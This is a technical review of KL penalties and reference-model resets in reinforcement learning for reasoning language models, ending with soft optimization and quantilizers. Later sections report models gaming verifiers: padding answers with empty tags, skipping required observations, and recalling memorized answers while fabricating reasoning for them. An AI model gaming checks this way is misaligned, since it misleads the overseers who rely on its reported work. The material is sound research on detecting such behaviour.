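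According to Jin and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that entropy falls fastest where a token's log-probability and advantage rise together, and that limiting updates on those tokens slows the collapse. Hao and colleagues agree that probability and advantage matter but dispute Cui and colleagues' estimate of the change in entropy, which assumes that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. In Hao and colleagues' tests on three models, that estimate had a rank correlation of 0.04 to 0.08 with the actual change, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula.

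In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to decide where to apply a KL penalty. They found that an ordinary entropy bonus could make the policy so random that training became unstable. Their method applies KL regularization only to tokens where entropy is already low, and more strongly to those that Cui and colleagues identified as driving the collapse. They report better scores than other entropy methods on models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The method also orders the training problems from easy to hard, so the selective penalty may account for only part of the gain.

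## Resetting the reference model during training

Developers can replace the reference model with a newer checkpoint to keep a KL penalty without a growing pull toward an old model. DeepSeek did this at fixed intervals when it trained R1-Zero, and NVIDIA did it when training stalled or got worse.

Over a long run, the policy tends to keep diverging from a fixed reference while the gains in accuracy shrink, so the divergence penalty can eventually cancel the effect of the reward. Something like this happened in Skywork-OR1, and He and colleagues responded by removing the penalty. Resetting the reference to the current policy instead reduces the divergence to zero, so the penalty has no effect until the policy changes again.

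### DeepSeek's fixed schedule

*DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps and kept β at 0.001 throughout. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it used 26 references in turn, starting with the original base model. Each was used for about 205,000 sampled responses. The first RL stage of the main R1 model used the same interval and β.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run shows that large-scale training can succeed when the reference model is reset along the way. It doesn't show how much the resets contributed, because DeepSeek reports no matching run with a fixed reference. The most visible jump in R1-Zero's accuracy and response length came at step 8,200, halfway between two resets, and DeepSeek attributes it to doubling the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at that step.

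### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* performed a hard reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes along with a spike in the KL divergence. Each reset replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reinitialized the optimizer's stored state. The paper trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 prompts, using roughly 16,000 GPU hours, with β at 0.0001. For most of the training, the prompt and response together could take up about 8,000 tokens. Besides validation scores and KL divergence, it monitored entropy and response length.

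They divided the training into eight successive runs.

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting setup: maths, code, science and logic puzzles, 16 responses per prompt | Responses shortened, then lengthened as scores rose; later, training became unstable and scores fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, otherwise the same setup | Scores kept improving while response length stayed fairly steady |
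| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly grew because the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalized responses that didn't end properly | Responses shortened a little, then scores levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Raised the number of responses per prompt to 32, with two hard resets | Response length and scores rose again |
| 8 | Doubled the token limit to 16,000 and returned to 16 responses | Small gains on hard maths, larger ones elsewhere |

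The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the starting model on maths benchmarks, 13.9 higher on coding, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 on science questions and 18.1 on instruction following. The paper's results section gives different gains for maths (15.7), science (25.9) and instruction following (22.0). Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of between the tags that the checker required, and so failed even simple arithmetic puzzles.

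These gains come from the whole recipe, which also included varied data, looser clipping, prompt filtering and a high sampling temperature, so they don't measure the effect of the resets alone.

### What NVIDIA's evidence isolates

The most informative comparison is between two ways of continuing Run 1. When the team trained for longer with the same settings, the validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. Scores kept improving after a hard reset with the setup otherwise unchanged. This is good evidence that a hard reset can rescue a failing run, though it is a single case on a small model.

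The team replaced the reference model and reinitialized the optimizer together and doesn't report doing either one alone, so it is unclear which part of the reset helped. They also don't report continuing Run 1 with β = 0, which would show whether the penalty had become the obstacle.

Reinitializing the optimizer could have a large effect. NVIDIA used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's update using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. If these averages no longer suit the current stage of training, updates can be too large or too small. But clearing them makes AdamW's first update move almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient is.

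NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL term "may increasingly dominate the loss", which shrinks the policy updates. This is hard to reconcile with such a small β. In GRPO, the reward weights each sampled token by its advantage, which typically has a size of about 1. NVIDIA's K3 penalty weights the token by $\beta(1-u)$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. If the token is less likely under the reference than under the policy, this weight is at most 0.0001. To match a typical advantage, the reference would have to make the token about 10,000 times as likely as the policy does.

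The penalty could still have more influence than these weights suggest. Right and wrong responses share many tokens, so the reward's gradients partly cancel, while the penalty's may add up. But the size of the KL term in the loss is poor evidence of its influence. At the first update on each batch, the advantages in every group sum to zero, so the reward part of the objective is zero and the KL term makes up the whole loss, even if it barely affects the gradient.

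Later runs are harder still to interpret. In Runs 6 and 7, the team doubled the number of responses per prompt when it did the hard resets, and more responses give the policy more chances to find a rare correct answer. In Run 3 the problem was repetition. A reset alone would not have fixed this, because a new reference taken from the end of that run would have repeated itself too, and the penalty would no longer have discouraged repetition. The team changed the reward instead.

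### How repeated resets add up

The formula for the ideal policy shows what resets should do when training works perfectly. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference and $\pi_k$ the policy at the end of stage $k$. Suppose the reward stays the same, training reaches the optimum in every stage, and each stage uses the previous stage's result as its reference. Then

$$\pi_k(y)\propto \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

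Substituting the result of each stage into the next gives, after $K$ stages,

$$\pi_K(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the ideal policy for a single stage with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/K$, so in theory, resetting the reference gradually weakens the penalty.

For example, with β = 0.2 and 0/1 rewards, each stage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5$, or about 148, so four stages multiply them by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. One stage at β = 0.05 gives the same factor. The table shows the effect on a reference model that starts with a 1% success rate.

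| Stage | Success rate at the end | KL from that stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.48 | 4.56 |
| 3 | 99.997% | 0.004 | 4.60 |
| 4 | 99.99998% | less than 0.001 | 4.61 |

By the third stage, the training code would report a divergence of almost zero, although the policy is 4.6 nats from the original model. A KL plot from a run with resets therefore doesn't show how far the policy has moved in total, which matters for safety arguments that depend on that distance.

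DeepSeek's 26 stages at β = 0.001 would be equivalent to a single stage at β of about 0.00004. But the ideal policy at β = 0.001 is already almost always correct, so the later stages would change almost nothing.

The β/K rule holds for the reverse KL. GRPO's usual penalty instead gives a forward KL gradient at each token, and resets then have a much stronger effect. In the earlier example, with β = 0.04 and a reference that succeeds 1% of the time, the ideal policy under a forward KL penalty was correct 96.0% of the time. A reset and a second stage raise this to 99.8%, while keeping the original reference and halving β gives only 98.0%. For a small β, each stage multiplies the share of wrong answers by roughly β, so $K$ stages leave about $\beta^K$, compared with $\beta/K$ for a single stage with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/K$.

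### Why resets still matter when β is tiny

As β approaches zero with 0/1 rewards, the ideal policy becomes the filtered model, which is the reference with every wrong answer removed. Resetting the reference then changes nothing, because there are no wrong answers left to remove. In Dymetman's example, the three correct responses have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 after the first stage, and these stay the same in every later stage.

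When rewards are verifiable and β is as small as in most reasoning recipes, the practical effect of a reset must come from incomplete optimization or from changes in the reward.

In a real run, optimization is always incomplete, and the policy picks up habits that don't affect the score. A penalty measured from the original reference keeps pushing the policy back from these changes. A reset removes that pressure, whether or not the changes are useful. The policy is then freer to improve, but the penalty no longer restores lost variety. Suppose that noisy training has moved the probabilities of Dymetman's three correct responses to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. With the original reference, the best policy still has the 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 split. After a reset, the best policy has the 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 split, so the narrower distribution becomes the training target.

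When the reward changes between stages, the exponent in the formula contains the sum of all the rewards used so far, so a preference learned in an early stage can remain after its reward is removed. Suppose β is 0.04 and the first stage adds a bonus of 0.1 for answers in a certain style, which the developer removes before the second stage. If the developer keeps the original reference, the bonus has no effect on the best policy in the second stage. After a reset, responses in that style remain about 12 times as likely, relative to equally good responses, as they were in the original model. At β = 0.001, the factor would be $e^{100}$.

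Sometimes this persistence is useful. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training a model to reason increasingly in a target language. Late in training, when the goal is reasoning almost entirely in that language, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. The original model would be a poor reference because its reasoning conflicts with that goal. Removing both the reset and the penalty lowered performance substantially, but this doesn't show what each contributed.

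### Resets against a weaker penalty

If a reset only weakened the penalty, a developer could lower β instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this with learned reward models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also derived the β/K result, but found that resets did better than it predicts.

In their main test, small models learned to summarize Reddit posts. A separate, stronger reward model stood in for human judgment, labelling the data used to train the ordinary reward model and judging the final summaries. This let the researchers compare the score the policy was maximizing with the score they cared about. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for training with and without resets. They ran a second test on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as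 the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's response to a reference response.

| Task | Model | Fixed reference (%) | With resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
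| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

Resets gave large improvements for three of the four summarization models. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β did as well as resets. Lowering β during training to match the formula's prediction for resets helped, but still did worse than resetting. In another comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 scored similarly on the reward model they were trained on, but the run with resets scored much higher on the stronger reward model.

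Ackermann and colleagues explain this by how sharply the reward changes when the policy's weights change. If a small change to the weights makes the reward collapse, the policy is probably exploiting a quirk of the reward model. In their runs, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset and then fell, mostly after the reward had levelled off. As it fell, the policy became less sensitive to small weight changes and the reward model became more accurate on its outputs, so the next stage started where the reward was more trustworthy. They therefore waited for a while after the reward levelled off before resetting, while the NVIDIA team treated a plateau as a reason to reset.

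Part of the gap may come from the form of the penalty. The runs used the standard GRPO penalty in the loss, which has a forward KL gradient, so the β/K rule doesn't describe them exactly. A fixed reference with β/K would therefore match resets less closely than assumed. But this can't easily explain why two runs with similar training rewards differed so much on the stronger judge.

The advantage did not carry over to the instruction task, where resets helped one model slightly and hurt two. Results also varied widely between runs. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fixed reference scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, while resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, higher in only one run. These runs also used early stopping, which may have left time for only a few resets.

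Their maths experiments, which use verifiable rewards, did not include resets. The evidence that resets do more than a weaker penalty therefore comes from tasks where the reward model can be wrong, and it may not apply to maths tasks with a verifier.

### Other ways to move or loosen the reference

Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced a precursor to reference resets, called Elastic Reset, in 2023 to reduce the drift of language models during RLHF. It periodically sets the policy back to a running average of its recent weights, then sets that average back to the initial model, whereas a reference reset moves the reference forward to the policy. Ackermann and colleagues, who include Noukhovitch, cite this work as a precedent for resetting at fixed intervals.

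Lowering β over time loosens the penalty without replacing the reference. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) does this in asynchronous training, where some GPUs generate responses while others update the weights. Its method minimizes the squared difference between the log-probability the policy gives a response and the one the ideal policy would give it. The method can learn from responses that much older copies of the policy produced.

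On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they lowered β from 0.012 to 0.004 over the first 500 steps. By the β/K rule, the final value corresponds to three completed stages at 0.012, with two resets between them. Lower final values tended to improve accuracy, but training became unstable near 0.003. When the GPUs synchronized their weights every four steps instead of every two, training was unstable even at 0.004. In a slightly shortened version of this setup, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs.

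Resets may have an advantage over lowering β in asynchronous training. Lowering β weakens the penalty on every change, while a reset keeps the full penalty on moves away from the recent policy. If a stale batch pushed the policy in a bad direction just after a reset, the penalty would resist it as strongly as before. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test this, nor did Shah and colleagues in their experiments with a lagging sampling policy, because both kept the original reference throughout. Resets would also complicate asynchronous training, because each one would change the ideal policy for every stored response and require recomputing any saved reference probabilities.

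Regularized Policy Gradient, the family of methods from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, also measures its penalty from a recent checkpoint, which it updates repeatedly during training. The more often a method resets its reference, the more its penalty resembles clipping. If the reference is reset after every batch, it is the sampling policy. The interval between resets determines how old the reference can get.

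### Resetting to the best checkpoint

The reference can be reset to the best checkpoint so far instead of the latest policy. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARMOR* and found that the KL penalty still couldn't prevent a decline.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with DAPO, the training reward and response length kept rising, but the score on AIME 2024 peaked after about 140 steps and then fell. The policy seemed to be learning solution patterns that worked on the training problems but didn't generalize. It wasn't exploiting a flaw in the reward, because training and testing used the same verifier.

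They then resumed training from the best checkpoint and used it as the reference for a KL penalty at several strengths (β). With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the score still fell, but later than without a penalty. With β at 1, it stayed stable but didn't improve. Measuring the penalty from the original base model instead made performance fall quickly. Moving the reference therefore worked better than keeping it fixed, but it didn't produce lasting improvement.

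Huang and colleagues argue that reverse KL allows a policy to drop most of the reference's methods as long as it keeps using a few. After 100 more steps with a larger β, the reverse KL from the reference had fallen sharply, but the forward KL, which rises when a policy drops methods, had fallen much less. This fits the earlier four-word example, in which a policy that had almost collapsed onto one word was still close to the reference in reverse KL.

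The explanation is incomplete, though, because their main experiments used the K3 estimator in the loss, and its forward KL gradient should discourage the policy from dropping the reference model's methods. They got similar results with half the squared log-ratio, which has a reverse KL gradient. The shared problem may therefore be that both penalties are computed only on responses that the current policy still produces.

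Their remedy fits this reading. For each prompt, they add one correct response sampled from the reference to the group, so that the policy keeps training on methods it has stopped using. They also replace the usual probability ratio with one for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which lets the probabilities of tokens that the reference favours change more before clipping applies. Training this way from the best DAPO checkpoint raised the 7B model's AIME 2024 score from 37.1% to 43.0% and an 8B Qwen3 model's from 37.0% to 48.1%. The researchers chose the checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which inflates these results. The gains on AIME 2025 were smaller, from 15.2% to 18.1% for the 7B model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for the 8B model.

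ARMOR's results seem to conflict with NVIDIA's, where a hard reset at a much smaller β restored progress. This could be because NVIDIA reinitialized the optimizer and trained on five kinds of task, while the ARMOR experiments used about 17,000 maths problems. More varied training data gives a policy less opportunity to learn patterns that work only on the training set, and resetting the reference model doesn't make the data more varied.

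In ARMOR, resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps worked better than never resetting it. ARMOR's reference supplies examples rather than a penalty, so a stale reference holds the policy back because its examples are outdated solutions. The quality of the starting checkpoint also mattered. When Huang and colleagues started from a checkpoint at step 200, after the score had already fallen, the model recovered, but its best score was well below that of the run started from step 140.

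## What models lose or change as they move away from the reference

Most of the comparisons so far scored models on the kind of task they were trained on. A policy that moves far from its reference may also forget other skills, mix languages, write reasoning that people can't follow, or learn to pass the verifier by a wrong method. Showing that a missing penalty causes any of these changes requires comparing runs that differ only in the penalty. Two projects did something close to this for forgetting, and both found that some form of penalty helped. The evidence that a missing penalty causes the other changes is weaker. Models trained with the penalty have also mixed languages and gamed rewards, and a badly configured server probably produced much of the unreadable text in one much-discussed measurement.

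### Forgetting general skills

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dropping the penalty has hidden downsides. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on about 20,000 questions with eight responses to each. They then tested it on maths questions with pictures (MathVista and MathVerse) and on broader tests of image understanding (MMStar and MMMU).

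| Training | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with a difficulty-adjusted penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

Without the penalty, the model learned faster and led on MathVista for most of the run. Later its score began to fall, while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model also did better on the general tests, and its scores varied less during training. Hong and colleagues conclude that the unpenalized model had moved so far from the reference that it lost some of the original model's knowledge. They plot the general scores but don't state them in the text, so the size of the loss is unclear.

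Dropping the penalty improves reasoning more narrowly than the total scores suggest. Of the four MathVista skills reported separately, only statistical reasoning shows a clear gap, where the unpenalized model scores 78.1% and the penalized one 69.4%. The two models are within 0.7 points of each other on the other three. If the penalty held back reasoning in general, the gap should have appeared in more than one skill.

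Hong and colleagues therefore weakened the penalty on correct responses, especially for hard problems, where it seemed most likely to obstruct learning. If a share $d$ of the responses to a prompt is wrong, they multiply β for the correct ones by $1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$. With eight responses, the factor is 0.91 when one is wrong, 0.49 when six are and 0.29 when seven are. Wrong responses keep the full penalty. This version scored higher than training without a penalty and was nearly as stable as training with the ordinary one.

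The final model, which was also trained with a stronger penalty on long wrong answers, improved on the general tests too, from 54.1% to 61.3% on MMStar and from 47.6% to 48.9% on MMMU. The training data included some general image questions, so the improvement may reflect new learning as well as better retention.

Other developers of image models change the penalty during training. According to Hong and colleagues, MM-Eureka first trains without it and then adds it in a second stage on specialized data, while OThink-MR1 raises it gradually. Both raise β over time instead of lowering it, perhaps because a model has more to lose once it has learned something.

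Models trained without a penalty for moving away from the reference don't always forget. Open-Reasoner-Zero improved in general knowledge, though it started as a base model and had no chat training to lose.

### Why a penalty on the whole policy limits correctness

A KL penalty measures every change in the policy, including the change from wrong answers to right ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, separates these effects. Let $q$ be the reference model's success rate and $z$ the policy's. Write $\pi^+$ for a policy's distribution over correct responses alone, and $\pi^-$ for its distribution over wrong ones. The forward KL then splits into three parts:

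$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)=d(q,z)+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+\|\pi^+)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^-\|\pi^-),$$

where $d(q,z)=q\log\frac{q}{z}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-z}$ compares only the two success rates. If the reference is imperfect, this part pulls the policy back toward the reference's error rate. The part with $\pi^-$ holds the policy to the reference's mix of wrong answers, which nobody needs to preserve.

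With 0/1 rewards and a forward KL penalty, the ideal policy's success rate is

$$z^*=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}.$$

Under a forward KL penalty with weight β, the best possible success rate is below 1 unless the reference is already perfect. If the reference succeeds 1% of the time, the best possible rate is 10% at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.001. Under a reverse KL penalty, the shortfall at a small β is far smaller. At the β most reasoning recipes use, the limit from either penalty is too slight to explain why some projects trained better without one.

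The Meituan researchers' alternative, Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL), keeps only the comparison between correct responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoKL}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+\,\|\,\pi^+).$$

Dymetman's five-response example shows the difference. The reference model is correct half the time, and its correct answers are split among three responses in the proportions 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The table compares four policies that, like the reference, split their wrong answers evenly. The penalties are in nats.

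| Policy | Success rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct responses in the original proportions | 95% | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Correct responses in the proportions 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 | 95% | 0.95 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Correct responses in the original proportions | 5% | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0 |

CoKL penalizes the policy for concentrating on one solution, but not for becoming more accurate. At any positive β, the ideal policy under CoKL is the filtered model, which an ordinary KL penalty approaches only as β shrinks to zero. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that CoKL doesn't penalize a loss of accuracy either. The reward guards against that loss when it covers the same prompts.

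The researchers tested the theory on a small network that chose among 200 actions, 12 of them correct for each type of problem. At a success rate of about 96%, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use than an entropy bonus or either direction of ordinary KL. This test used exact gradients, so it doesn't show how well CoKL works with sampled text.

### What the conditioned penalty preserved

The CoKL researchers tested whether a language model forgets maths while learning to chat. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on maths with RL for 200 steps and used the resulting models as references. They then trained these models on chat for another 600 to 800 steps, with a learned reward model scoring the responses.

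The penalized runs mixed maths prompts into the chat training and applied the KL term only to those prompts. The prompts came from a pool of 512 problems, and the CoKL runs used only those that the reference had solved at least once in eight attempts. CoKL raises the probability of the reference's correct solutions and lowers the probability of the current policy's correct solutions. These effects cancel when the two models produce correct solutions in the same proportions.

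The table shows average accuracy on three maths tests (in percent) and the reward model's score on chat.

| Chat training | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
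| Forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its maths ability and the largest lost about a fifth. With either forward penalty, the models kept much more. CoKL did better than the ordinary forward KL mostly in chat, where its scores were 6.9 points higher for the smallest model and 1.2 to 1.5 points higher for the others. On maths, the two differed by less than a point at every size.

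The reverse KL, the direction used in GRPO's published objective, did much worse on the largest model. Although the penalty is meant to protect the model's abilities, maths accuracy fell to 23.6%, compared with 56.0% for the model trained without any penalty. The researchers chose its β of 0.001 by testing the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and that value may not have suited the larger one.

These runs don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the run without one also saw no maths prompts during chat training. Rehearsing old problems might be enough to prevent forgetting. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CoKL lost almost all of its maths advantage over the unpenalized run when the part that trains on the reference's correct solutions was removed. With only that part, which is plain imitation of those solutions, it kept nearly all of the advantage. So the method seems to work mainly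 by rehearsing correct solutions. A run that mixes in the same maths prompts with an ordinary maths reward and no KL penalty would show how much the penalty adds.

Sampling may explain why CoKL maintained any accuracy, even though the reward covered only chat during this stage and the exact CoKL penalty ignores accuracy. If none of the policy's eight attempts at a maths problem is correct, training has no correct attempts to make less likely and only makes the reference's correct solutions more likely. By the researchers' formula, the resulting push toward a higher success rate $z$ is proportional to $(1-z)^8/z$. This is 4.3 at a success rate of 10% but only 0.008 at 50%, so the protection becomes strong only after the model has lost much of its ability. It applied to about 16% of the maths prompts for the smallest model and 3% for the largest.

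The experiment also measures how much maths a model forgets while RL with a learned reward model trains it to chat, whereas reasoning recipes mostly train the model on maths and code. An independent model's ratings of the chat responses agreed only moderately with the reward model's scores (rank correlation 0.40).

To show that a penalty for moving away from the reference prevents forgetting in reasoning RL, researchers would need to train on maths at several values of the penalty weight β and then test skills absent from the training data. They should compare models at the same maths score rather than the same number of steps, because a penalty usually slows learning, and the penalized model may have forgotten less simply because it learned less.

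A model could also lose its safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanovic et al., 2026) found strong safety vulnerabilities in DeepSeek-R1 compared with its non-reasoning counterpart. But DeepSeek trained R1 with the penalty and started from the base model, not from its finished chat model, so the comparison doesn't show that RL removed existing protections or that a missing penalty was responsible. A direct test would start RL from a model that already refuses harmful requests and track how often it refuses them at different values of β.

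### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and its text was hard to read. Its training used a KL penalty and regular reference resets throughout. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages.

A small KL penalty does little to discourage switching languages. If the reference model would switch from English to Chinese in one of every thousand solutions and the policy now does so in all of them, the switch adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.007 of a reward point at DeepSeek's β of 0.001. The rest of the passage adds little, because the reference predicts each token from the text before it and so also gives Chinese a high probability after the switch. A habit that raised the success rate by one percentage point would outweigh that penalty. Each reset would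 also have copied into the new reference whatever language mixing the policy had learned by then.

To address this problem, DeepSeek added a reward to the main R1 model's training for the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, language consistency gradually got worse without this reward and stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same, and coding scores dropped slightly. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second RL stage, because higher temperatures there led to incoherent text.

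This test links the improvement to the language reward, not to the penalty. Researchers could test the penalty by counting words outside the target language in runs with no penalty, a fixed reference and a moving reference. If staying close to the reference prevents language mixing, the count should be lowest with the fixed reference and should rise after each reset of the moving one.

### Reasoning that is hard to read

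Researchers disagree about what makes reasoning legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three approaches in earlier work: whether a weaker model can use the text to reject bad responses, whether a human could follow it (as judged by an AI), and whether human readers find it interpretable. It also warns that each step can look coherent while the text skips reasoning that only a strong model can fill in, a problem that counting strange words would miss.

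Measurements can also go wrong because of how the model is hosted. An earlier paper had reported that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote gibberish when it answered hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the test with the same code and questions but a different hosting company. GPT-4o graded the reasoning both times, giving higher scores to less readable text. The average fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5, whereas 60 responses (about 20%) had scored 7 or more in the original test.

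The new host's copy of R1 also gave fewer wrong answers, 28.8% compared with 40.3%. On the questions where the original text had been least readable, it got 48% wrong instead of 78%. This suggests that the original host had set the model up badly. The earlier paper's author called the argument "pretty convincing" and said the grader had also given bad scores to some text that was legible but hard to follow. He still thought a model might get some use from text that people can't read, even if clearer reasoning would help it more.

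*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that OpenAI's models have also produced unreadable reasoning, and describes the difficulty of reproducing it in open models and the limits of AI judges. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained these models, including their training objectives, so these cases can't show whether a missing penalty is responsible.

The Kevin project comes closest to a controlled test. A penalty didn't stabilize a model that drifted into nonsense, though the runs may have been too short to show a benefit. A better test would continue each run well past the point where the nonsense usually begins and sample text directly from the training system to rule out hosting errors.

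### Passing the check by the wrong method

Liu and colleagues argued that a verifier removes the need for the penalty, but a verifier can accept a response that no developer would want. Liao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on video questions, even though they used a penalty.

In one version of their task, the model had to write down what it observed in the video before answering, and a program rewarded it for using the right format. The model sometimes left out the observation and still got the reward. After they added a reward for length, some responses contained extra sets of empty tags, which made them longer but added no thought. With their default β of 0.0001, a policy that always wrote such an empty response would lose about 0.0014 of a point, even if the reference wrote one only once in a million attempts.

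They don't say how often this happened. Their run without the penalty collapsed, so they couldn't tell whether cheating would have been more common without it. Xie and colleagues found similar tricks in their logic puzzles, but they trained only with a penalty. Both groups responded by changing the reward.

A verifier can also accept a right answer that the model didn't work out. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, studied models that had already seen the answers to their RL problems. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 medical exam questions, mostly giving it only the final answers, and then ran RL on the same questions. Accuracy on the exam benchmark rose from 49.5% to 61.2%. But among correct responses to the training questions, a judge rated the reasoning worse after RL than before. Lin and colleagues believe the model was recalling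 answers and then inventing reasons for them.

Anchoring the policy to the starting model would give little protection here, because that model can already recall the answers. Lin and colleagues considered rewarding the policy for increasing its KL divergence from a reference that takes shortcuts. They rejected this because the divergence has no upper limit, so a policy could keep increasing it without reasoning any better.

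Instead, they put the correct answer in the prompt to generate examples of reasoning written to fit that answer. A correct response earned an extra reward only if a judge preferred it to more than half of these examples. This raised the average score on six medical and biology tests from 53.0% with ordinary RL to 55.4%. Their main comparisons change the reward and not the penalty. They judge the quality of the reasoning but don't count how often the model cheats.

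Measuring cheating requires a second check that training doesn't reward. DeepSeek had one by accident when it trained with its helpfulness reward model, and performance on Codeforces fell while the reward kept rising. For code, researchers could keep some tests hidden and count the programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones.

An experiment would give evidence that an anchor prevents gaming if the share of bad programs among passing ones stayed near its starting value with the penalty and rose without it. The runs compared would need to pass the visible tests equally often.

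## Safety arguments that need a trusted reference

Hidden tests can measure frequent cheating, but not behaviour too rare to appear in testing. If a model would delete a user's backups in one of every million responses, a test of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing no such response.

Soft optimization offers a way to argue that such behaviour stays rare without observing it. The idea is to improve on a trusted policy by a limited amount instead of maximizing the reward outright. The argument runs as follows:

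1. The trusted policy almost never does anything catastrophic.
2. The trained policy is only a limited reweighting of the trusted policy, so no kind of response becomes very much more likely than it was.
3. Therefore the trained policy almost never does anything catastrophic either.

This argument would hold even if the reward favoured the catastrophe, which makes it useful to anyone who expects rewards to have flaws. For a reasoning model trained with a KL penalty, the reference model is the obvious candidate for the trusted policy. Whether the conclusion follows then depends on what "limited" means, because a limit on KL divergence only loosely restricts the probability of rare events.

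### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor formalized the argument in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by estimated reward and samples at random from the best fraction $q$. To approximate one with $q=0.01$, a developer could sample 1,000 responses from the trusted policy, score them, and pick one at random from the top ten.

Each action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero. No action therefore gains more than a factor of $1/q$. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the cost of action $a$, which the estimated reward may leave out entirely, then

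$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,c(a),$$

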